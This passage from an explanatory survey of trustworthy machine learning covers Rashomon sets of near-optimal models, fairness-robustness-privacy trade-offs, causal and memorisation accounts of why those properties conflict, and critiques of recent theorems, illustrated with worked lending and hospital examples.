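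Their explanation is partly geometric. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ that behaves almost identically. If the set of good complex models has room for ten separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, so at least ten simple models are good. The argument depends on simple models always being close by, which Rudin and colleagues consider reasonable for trees because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones.

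Lesia Semenova and colleagues suggested in 2023 that noise is one reason the sets of almost equally accurate models are large. If outcomes are partly random, a model's loss on the training data is a poor guide to its loss on new cases, and complex models overfit more easily. When analysts notice this, they switch to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those models are close to the best.

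In the lending example, the 400 borrowers with mixed records are about as likely to repay as not, so how a rule treats them hardly affects its accuracy. Suppose instead that 10% of those with only a steady income had repaid, while 90% of those with a clean record and a long job had. The "steady income" rule would then be 58% accurate and the "clean record" rule 90%.

Noise therefore makes it likely that an accurate, readable model exists, but not that this model is also fair or robust.

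### Searching the whole set

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, a program that lists every near-optimal tree up to a given depth. Another program can then search the list for the tree that scores best on some other property. Arslan and colleagues note that ten features and a depth of four can give more than 10¹² trees, so their program produces the best trees first. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), Heile, McTavish and colleagues recover almost the whole set with far less time and memory.

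In *The Rashomon Set Has It All* (2026), Hsu, Cao, Semenova and Zhong searched sets of small, almost equally accurate decision trees for ones that also had other desirable properties. They used seven metrics, covering properties such as fairness, stability, robustness and privacy. For each metric, the set almost always contained a tree that matched or beat the methods designed to optimise that property. Because the trees were small, they were also readable. But the researchers evaluated each property separately, so the fairest tree may not have been the most robust one. A search through a million trees will also find some that look fair by luck, so anyone choosing a tree this way should check it on new data.

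*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon Sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) tests accuracy, fairness and simplicity together. It uses a solver to find the largest and smallest gap between groups among all models that are accurate enough and small enough. When the solver finishes, it has proved that no model in the class that meets these limits has a smaller gap on the training data. Such a proof could matter in American law, where an employer may defend unequal outcomes by showing that no equally effective policy would discriminate less.

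The tolerance is a percentage of the difference between the best model's error and the error of always giving the most common answer. Scoring systems add up whole-number points for each feature. On COMPAS, they needed at least 14 non-zero coefficients at a tolerance of 1%, but only five at 20%. Smaller models also had a narrower range of possible gaps between groups. This is consistent with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's finding that simplifying a rule can make it less fair.

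However, the limits depend on the kind of model. The next table gives the range of the parity gap in data on Taiwanese credit-card customers, at a tolerance of 10%. A negative gap means the model predicts default more often for women than for men.

| Kind of model | Largest size allowed | Lowest gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system | 15 coefficients | −21.5 points | +12.0 points |
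| Scoring system | 9 coefficients | −12.4 points | −0.9 points |
| Decision diagram | 4 questions | −29.2 points | +20.2 points |

Langlade and colleagues go too far in concluding from the second row that discrimination against women is "certifiably inevitable" for such small scoring systems. The figures are averages over five samples of 500 people. The highest gap averages −0.9 points with a standard deviation of 10.8, so it must have been positive in at least one sample. In that sample, some equally small scoring system predicted default more often for men.

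Decision diagrams, which are like trees whose branches can merge, had a wide range in both directions with only four questions. But each question can combine many features in a weighted sum, so even a four-question diagram may be hard to read.

Langlade and colleagues did not include robustness. Neither study therefore establishes whether a single small model can be accurate, fair and robust at once.

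### The fragility of short rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a program tries in order. The "clean record" rule is a very short one: if the applicant has missed payments, refuse, and otherwise approve. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proved that such lists are easy to upset. Suppose each rule checks one yes-or-no feature and gives the most common answer for the people it catches, and the first rule refuses. An attacker who can change one feature per person can then raise the error rate by at least

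(n₊ − n̄₊)/n

where n is the number of people, n₊ the number who would repay, and n̄₊ the number of those whom the list refuses before it reaches its first approving rule. The attacker can make any other good borrower match the first rule, which refuses them. In the example, 504 borrowers repaid, 130 of whom had missed payments, so the error rate must rise by at least 37.4 points. It actually rises by 74.4 points, because the attacker can also get defaulters approved. If rules check several features each, the attacker may have to change more features to be sure of this damage.

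Hsu and colleagues also attacked every near-optimal tree of depth four or less on COMPAS, the credit-card data and the FICO data, changing one yes-or-no feature per person. All but one of the trees lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy.

This attack is severe because flipping a yes-or-no feature can be a large change. A lending rule that considers missed payments ought to respond to them, yet the test counts any departure from the original correct answer as an error. The theorem also doesn't compare short lists with complex models, which may be just as fragile. It doesn't contradict *The Rashomon Set Has It All* either, since a tree can be as robust as those produced by specialised methods if those trees are fragile too.

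### Switching to another model

The set offers another kind of protection. Suppose an attacker learns that the bank uses the "steady income" rule and falsifies that feature in every application. Accuracy falls to zero. If the bank switches to "clean record", accuracy on the same falsified applications is 74.4%. Hsu and colleagues call this reactive robustness. For two models f and g, with L′ the error rate on the attacked data,

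|L′(f) − L′(g)| ≤ the share of attacked inputs on which f and g disagree

A replacement can therefore help only if it disagrees with the old model on the attacked inputs.

They tested this on six datasets, each with a set of about 100,000 to 1.5 million trees. They attacked the best tree and ran the other trees on the same altered data. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on clean data tended to do better on the altered data, with rank correlations above 0.7 on four of the datasets.

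Switching doesn't make any single model robust, since the attacker can learn the new rule and falsify clean records next. Attacking several models together is harder. When Hsu and colleagues looked for changes that would fool up to ten trees at once, the attacks became weaker as the number of trees grew. They stopped at ten because the search time grows exponentially with the number of trees. The trees came from samples of only 100 records, so the result may not hold for larger datasets.

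Switching models also affects honest applicants. "Steady income" and "clean record" disagree on 400 of the 1,000 borrowers, so switching between them reverses 40% of decisions. This disagreement stops an attack on one model from working on the other, but it also makes the bank's decisions less consistent.

Releasing more than one model also reduces privacy. A small tree reveals little about its training data, but different trees divide the data in different ways, so together they reveal more. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 records, released up to 200 of the trees and used a program to reconstruct the records. On the COMPAS data, releasing more trees raised the accuracy of the best available tree when the original one was attacked, but it also lowered the reconstruction error, meaning the records were recovered more accurately. Accuracy under attack rose by about two points for each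 one-point fall in reconstruction error on COMPAS, but by only about one point on the FICO data.

The bank could avoid much of this leak by keeping its alternative models secret, as Hsu and colleagues suggest. An auditor who wants to check whether a fairer model was available would then have to search for one independently or trust the bank's search. If the bank used several models in rotation, their decisions would also reveal information.

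### A stable set and an unstable choice

The set of models whose error rates are within ε of the lowest possible changes little when the data change slightly. If K of n records change, every model's error rate changes by at most K/n, and so does the lowest possible error rate. A model within ε of the best therefore stays within ε + 2K/n. Hsu and colleagues changed up to 6% of the records in four datasets, with ε set to 0.03. The theorem guarantees only that the trees in the original set stay within 0.15 of the best, but more than 80% of them stayed within 0.03.

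A second theorem covers changes in the population, provided that people with the same features repay as often as before. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two populations, a measure of how much their distributions differ, is at most ε²/8, models within ε/2 of the best stay within ε of the best. For ε = 0.02, the divergence can be at most 0.00005. That would allow the share of applicants with a steady income to move from 50% to about 50.5%, so the guarantee would not cover a recession.

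With a stored set, the bank can avoid retraining when it removes records. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* proves that the best tree for the remaining records is already in the original set if the tolerance is large enough. For ten records removed out of 1,000, a tolerance of two percentage points is enough.

But the bank uses only one model, and its choice can change abruptly even if the set hardly changes. Suppose five of the borrowers with a clean record and a long job had defaulted. "Steady income" would be more accurate than "clean record" (74.1% versus 73.9%). A bank that picks the more accurate of these two rules would then reverse its decisions on 400 borrowers.

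### Different decisions and different explanations

Two models that give yes-or-no answers can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. The share of people on whom a model in the set disagrees with the best one is therefore at most

2·L(f̂) + ε

Langlade and colleagues credit this bound to Marx, Calmon and Ustun. With the bank's lowest error of 25.6% and ε = 0.01, two good models could disagree on up to 52% of borrowers. If the lowest error were 5%, they could disagree on at most 11%. Noise therefore makes more decisions depend on which model is chosen, although it also makes accurate simple models easier to find.

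*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) treats disagreement among models that are good enough for someone to use as a form of arbitrariness. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports a set of over two million trees that gave conflicting predictions for about 52% of cases, a share known as the set's ambiguity. A case counts even if only one tree disagrees, so adding trees can raise the ambiguity but never lower it. The number of people who get a different answer from a large share of the models would be more informative.

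A proof of individual fairness doesn't rule out this arbitrariness. Each of the four lending rules ignores the applicant's group and treats identical applicants identically, but one rule approves an applicant with only a steady income and the other three refuse the same applicant.

Explanations can differ between models that make the same decision. All four rules approve an applicant with all three good features. The sufficient explanation is "steady income" under the first rule, "clean record" under the second, any two of the features under the third and all three under the fourth. Each explanation is correct for its rule, so better explanation methods can't remove this instability. It is separate from the instability of attributions that change within one model.

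The choice among equally accurate models also affects advice to refused applicants. Someone with none of the three features might learn that a steady income would get her approved. If she finds a steady job but the bank has meanwhile switched to the model that uses "clean record", the bank will refuse her again.

The models in Rudin and colleagues' comparison differed in the same way. They scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose:

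| Model | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Additive model | 1% | 8% | 0% |

An analyst who saw only the logistic regression would conclude that credit use was the most important of the three variables, but the additive model hardly depends on it. Reporting the range of its importance across many good models would more accurately reflect what the data show.

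### Beyond trees and tables

Programs can list or closely approximate the whole set of near-optimal models only when the models are fairly simple, such as small trees, scoring systems and additive models. For neural networks, researchers have to work with a sample. Hsu and colleagues found similar benefits from switching in small networks, but they used loose tolerances. In one experiment, a network counted as near-optimal if its loss was up to 80% higher than the best network's. Privacy leakage was also less regular, and releasing more networks did not always increase it.

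Rudin and colleagues make their case mainly for noisy tabular data. Most photographs of animals have an obvious correct label, so noise gives less reason to expect a simple model to match a deep network's accuracy. Accurate image classifiers must also give the same label to most ordinary test images, but they can still respond differently to attacks.

Hsu and colleagues tested whether switching to another equally accurate model reduces the damage from an attack. They used ten classifiers that recognise animals by first scoring concepts that people can understand. The classifiers shared most of their network and averaged 97.3% accuracy. An attack on one of them reduced its accuracy to 44.0%, while the other nine averaged 61.7% on the same altered images. Switching therefore recovered about a third of the lost accuracy.

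## General theories of why the properties conflict

Searching among equally accurate models can make an apparent conflict between two properties disappear, but some conflicts would remain in every model. Researchers have variously attributed conflicts between properties to how training methods are designed, the correlations a model learns, the rare examples it has to memorise, or the task itself.

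### A catalogue of harmful side effects

In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) looked for cases where a standard method for improving one property harms another. The paper covers fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (estimating how uncertain a model's predictions are). Each of these five properties could be harmed by methods for the other four, which gives 20 combinations. The paper has examples of 19, but none of a fairness method that harms explainability.

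Conformal prediction is one example. It gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. If the sets miss the right answer more often for one group, a developer can give that group larger sets. But people decide more accurately with smaller sets, so this correction can make the accuracy of their final decisions less equal between groups.

Cresswell concludes that methods designed for one property at a time undermine each other when combined, and that researchers should design for all the properties jointly. One proposal is to treat each property as a separate objective and adjust all the methods' settings together, looking for changes that improve some objectives without worsening others.

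Cresswell's evidence doesn't show that such harms are commonplace, because it deliberately leaves out helpful interactions and gives one harmful example per direction. Helpful interactions can also be found. For example, adversarial training makes image gradients more readable, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that it also protects against corrupted training data. The catalogue is a good reason to test for side effects, but it doesn't explain why they occur.

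### Conflicting demands for invariance

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, do offer an explanation. They define each property as invariance, meaning that something about the model stays the same under a given set of changes:

| Property | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The protected attribute | The predictions, or their distribution |
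| Robustness | The environment, such as the population or the way people take measurements | The model's behaviour or its loss |
| Privacy | One person's record in the training data | The distribution of the trained model's outputs |
| Explainability | Irrelevant features | The prediction, which should still respond predictably to relevant ones |

Taturyan and colleagues similarly defined fairness as stability, but Binkyte and colleagues extend the idea to conflicts between properties. A model can increase its accuracy by using every correlation in its data, but it must avoid using some of them to satisfy each property.

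Fairness, robustness and privacy conflict in this sense only because the model must also be accurate. A bank that approves every applicant makes decisions that are invariant to all three kinds of change. An accurate model has to respond to its inputs, and it may need the correlations that one property forbids in order to satisfy another.

The proposed solution is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Binkyte and colleagues illustrate it with simulated hospital patients, where a model predicts who will be readmitted within 30 days. They sort the paths in the graph as follows:

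- **Keep:** age affects lab results, which affect readmission. Hospital policy also affects readmission.
- **Block:** age affects readmission directly, and also through the type of insurance, which they treat as an unfair stand-in for age.
- **Ignore:** each hospital's equipment leaves its own artefact in the data, which has no effect on readmission.

Age group is 0 or 1, and so is insurance type. The equations are roughly

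labs = 0.8·age + noise
readmission score = 1.5·labs + 1.5·insurance + 0.2·age + policy + noise

Age also strongly affects insurance, with a coefficient of 2.5. The three hospitals' policies add 0.2, 0.8 and −0.3 to the score, and the hospitals' artefacts average 0, 1.5 and 3. Being in age group 1 raises the score by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 through the labs, by 0.2 directly, and by 1.5 more if it changes the patient's insurance. A penalty on the overall gap between age groups suppresses all three effects, although only the last two count as unfair.

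Binkyte and colleagues generated 6,000 patients, trained on 70% of them and averaged the results over five runs. To test robustness, they left the third hospital's patients out of training and then tested on them.

| Method | Inputs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | Age, labs, insurance, artefact | Competitive accuracy, but worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Noise added to every feature for privacy | The same | Less accurate, and an attacker can still infer insurance |
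| Penalty on the gap between age groups | Labs, insurance, artefact | Fair, but less accurate and more reliant on the artefact |
| Training on varied hospitals and altered insurance | Labs, insurance, artefact | Best on robustness |
| Selection of inputs by causal graph | Labs, hospital | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

The comparison strongly favored the last method. The fairness score measures how much a prediction changes when the insurance type changes, so it is zero for a model that doesn't use insurance type as an input. The explainability score is the share of variation in the predictions that comes from labs and hospital, so a model with only those inputs gets a perfect score, as Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. The last method's model was also the only one with hospital as a direct input. That is presumably why it was the most accurate even though it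 ignored insurance and age, which both affect readmission in the simulation.

Its loss on robustness is more informative. The graph shows that hospital policy matters, but not what an unfamiliar hospital's policy will be. The winning method had trained on four additional simulated hospitals.

### Problems with the causal solution

Binkyte and colleagues argue that robust models should rely on the direct causes of an outcome, because these stay predictive when the environment changes. In their graph, the direct causes of readmission are lab results, hospital policy, insurance and age. A robust model should therefore use insurance and age even though fairness is a reason to exclude them, a conflict that the graph makes easier to see but doesn't remove.

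They partly avoid the loss of accuracy by redefining accuracy. Interventional accuracy is performance after specified changes to the world, rather than on the existing data. If those changes cut the link between insurance and readmission, a model loses no interventional accuracy by ignoring insurance. But a hospital planning its beds has to predict readmissions among its actual patients, for whom insurance is still linked to readmission.

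The graph may also be unknown or disputed. Hardt and colleagues' two lending scenarios have identical statistics but different causes, which supports the claim that data alone cannot show which correlations are legitimate. For the same reason, data may not reveal an error in the graph. For example, if patients with poor insurance get their lab tests later, the lab results carry some of the influence that the model was supposed to exclude. An earlier paper by Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (2025), suggests that heavy policing of Black neighbourhoods might account for part of the racial gap in COMPAS scores. People disagree about how large that part is, and whoever draws the graph has to take a position on it.

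People who agree on the graph may still disagree about which paths are fair. Binkyte and colleagues accept that these disputes are about values, and that a graph can make them explicit but not resolve them.

Their definition of explainability also includes a judgement about which reasons are good. Anyone can find out why the bank that openly penalises group 1 refused an applicant, but its rule fails their test of explainability if group membership counts as irrelevant. Fairness and explainability therefore overlap by definition.

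### What a robust model has to know

A theorem seems to support the causal account. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment, those decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its success.

Suppose a lender gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 4 from each default, so that lending pays only if at least 80% of borrowers repay. She has to make the same decision about everyone. We tell her that a random share q of all borrowers will be forced to default, and raise q until she stops lending. If p is the normal repayment rate, an optimal lender stops when

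(1 − q)·p = 0.8

If she stops at q = 1/9, p must be 0.9. We then tell her that everyone will also be given a steady income, and repeat the test. If she stops at about q = 0.16 instead, repayment must have risen to 95%, so income affects repayment. If she still stops at 1/9, changing everyone's income makes no difference to the repayment rate, even if people with steady incomes repay more often in the data.

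The proof uses the same idea with arbitrary mixtures of changes to every relevant variable, including those the agent never sees. It assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and that its decision does not affect the environment, and it excludes rare, finely tuned cases. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. When the agent's shortfall is small, the error grows in proportion to it. Conversely, Richens and Everitt proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

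The theorem's conditions are much stronger than ordinary robustness. An adversarially trained image classifier has to resist only small changes to pixels, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has learned what causes what. Later work generalizes the theorem. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires good performance only on average, and concludes that agents need whatever predictive structure their tasks test. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that see only part of their environment. In the limiting case it describes, every state looks the same to the agent, so the agent's best behaviour doesn't depend on how the environment changes and can't be used to reconstruct those changes.

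Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract an interpretable causal model from any sufficiently robust system. Such a model would explain the lending market, but not necessarily how the lender reaches her decisions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. It makes the same distinction, since an agent's behaviour encodes a model of the world that the agent may not use when it decides. The theorem does not imply fairness either, because an agent that knows how age affects readmission can use this knowledge to discriminate.

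*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models trained only on features that plausibly cause the outcome with models trained on every available feature. It covered 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, and tested the models in both the original population and a different one. The models with all the features were more accurate in both populations in every task. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between populations, and specialised causal learning methods did no better.

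*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the relationship between several of the causal features and the outcome changed across populations, while some non-causal features remained reliable. The experiment therefore violated the assumptions under which causal features should do better. This defends the theory, but it also means that a feature labelled "causal" may not stay predictive.

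The result is compatible with the robust-agents theorem, which allows an agent to use evidence other than causes. For example, fever is an effect of infection, and a good doctor uses it to diagnose one. If a patient has taken a drug that lowers fever, the doctor gives less weight to a normal temperature. She needs causal knowledge to make this adjustment, but she would do worse if she ignored symptoms.

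### Rare examples and memorisation

Another account starts from how models learn about unusual cases. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning a large number of small subgroups with only a few examples each. A model may have to memorise these examples because it has no others from which to learn the pattern. Li and colleagues use a definition by Vitaly Feldman. The memorisation score of an example x with label y is

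mem = P(correct on x, trained with x) − P(correct on x, trained without x)

where the probabilities are over the randomness in training. Suppose the bank's model would be right about an applicant with an unusual career 95% of the time if her record were in the training data, and 30% of the time if it were not. Her score is then 0.65. Someone with a typical career might score close to zero, because thousands of similar records would teach the model the same thing.

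Feldman proved that when much of the data lies in such a tail, a model has to memorise rare examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. A limit on memorisation therefore mostly costs people with unusual records. Differential privacy is such a limit. It requires that including one person's record multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. It follows that

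mem ≤ (e^ε − 1)·P(correct on x, trained without x) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the model can be right about the unusual applicant at most 33% of the time instead of 95%. If the model would be right about a typical applicant 95% of the time without her record, the limit hardly reduces its accuracy for her. With ε = 1, the limit for the unusual applicant rises to 82%.

The usual method of private training can make this problem worse. It caps how strongly each example can change the model, then adds noise. Suppose 95 typical examples each pull the model in one direction with strength 1, and five rare examples each pull it in the opposite direction with strength 10. A cap of 1 lowers the rare examples' share of the total pull from 34% to 5%.

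Li and colleagues stress that only some rare examples are worth memorising. A model should learn from a correctly labelled photograph of a lobster half hidden by its background, but ignore a photograph of a crab mislabelled as a lobster. Both are hard to fit, so a method that suppresses one may also suppress the other.

The claim that limits on memorisation harm minorities is better supported for privacy than for robustness. On robustness, Li and colleagues cite one study in which adversarial training left out examples that are hard to memorise, and another in which adversarially trained models memorised more examples overall. Both could be true if these models memorise many moderately unusual examples but not the hardest ones, though the survey does not settle this.

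Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, had made the broader claim that overfitting and memorisation underlie the side effects of defences in general. They used it to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments confirmed both. Successful predictions are better evidence for a theory than its fit to known results. But their framework also includes many other factors, such as a model's size and the distance of examples from the decision boundary, so it is hard to say which results would count against it.

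### A cost that no method removes

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues that some conflict remains whatever the method. Let group b make up a share p of the population and have an average cost of a_b, such as its error rate. If r is the cost for everyone else divided by a_b, the overall average cost is

a = a_b·[p + (1 − p)·r]

Equality means r = 1, so a equals a_b. The average therefore cannot be lower than the lowest cost any rule can achieve for group b.

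Suppose a fifth of applicants belong to group b, and no rule can get the group's error rate below 20%, while 5% is possible for everyone else. The most accurate rule has an average error of 8%, and r, the ratio of the lower error rate to the higher, is 0.25. Raising r to 0.5 means raising the other group's error to 10%, which raises the average to 12%. Full equality raises the other group's error and the average to 20%. Group b gains nothing from either change, so this is levelling down.

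Than summarises the theorem as saying that any rule is "either bad or unfair", which is too strong. If the lowest possible error is 10% in both groups, the most accurate rule can also be perfectly equal. Fairness reduces accuracy in this theorem only if one group is harder to predict than the other. The theorem also does not apply to demographic parity, although Than lists it among the criteria the framework covers. The "cost" in that case is the approval rate, which a bank can reduce to zero in every group by refusing everyone. The theorem needs only one fairness criterion, whereas the impossibility results about COMPAS concern several at once.

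A second theorem concerns tasks without noise, where a perfect rule exists but the learner has only limited data. Than proves that for any learning method, the expected value of a ratio similar to r is at least 1/4 in the worst case. Than interprets this as unavoidable unfairness, but a ratio of 1 means equality, so a lower bound of 1/4 doesn't rule equality out. Than also claims that strict fairness can require exponentially more data, but the bound behind this claim also holds for learners that ignore fairness, so it doesn't show that fairness is the cause.

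A third theorem replaces the lowest loss achievable by any rule with the lowest loss achievable within a chosen class of models. This links fairness to explainability. If the bank allows only short decision trees, and no short tree predicts group b well, equality requires a greater loss than it would with a complex model. Better features or a larger class of models can reduce this loss, but neither is a change to the training method.

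### Where the accounts make different predictions

These accounts predict different results if the bank changes its data:

| Change | If memorisation is the cause | If conflicting invariances are the cause | If unequal difficulty is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples of rare groups | The conflict shrinks | It remains if the forbidden correlations still predict the outcome | It remains |
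| Better features for the harder group | Little changes | It shrinks if the features lie on permitted paths | It shrinks |
| Training in more varied environments | Little changes | Conflicts over unstable correlations shrink | Little changes |

No study has compared all three explanations in this way, but some earlier results help distinguish them. In the example with two bell curves, equal errors and robustness required different thresholds even though the distributions were fully known. The conflict arose because one class was more spread out than the other, which is closest to Than's explanation. It did not depend on a misleading correlation that a causal graph could have identified. There were also no training examples to memorise, so memorisation cannot explain every conflict.

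The CIFAR-10 results also count against an explanation based only on rare classes, since adversarial training hurt performance on cats more than on cars and neither class is rare. Individual cat pictures may still be more unusual than car pictures. If so, adding pictures of unusual cats should narrow the gap, but the gap should persist if the cause is that cats are harder to tell from dogs.

None of these accounts covers verifiability. Adding it to the invariance account would be difficult, because that account defines properties by how a model's behaviour responds to changes, and networks that behave identically can differ in how hard they are to verify. The accounts also do not explain the accuracy that certified training loses because its bounds are loose.
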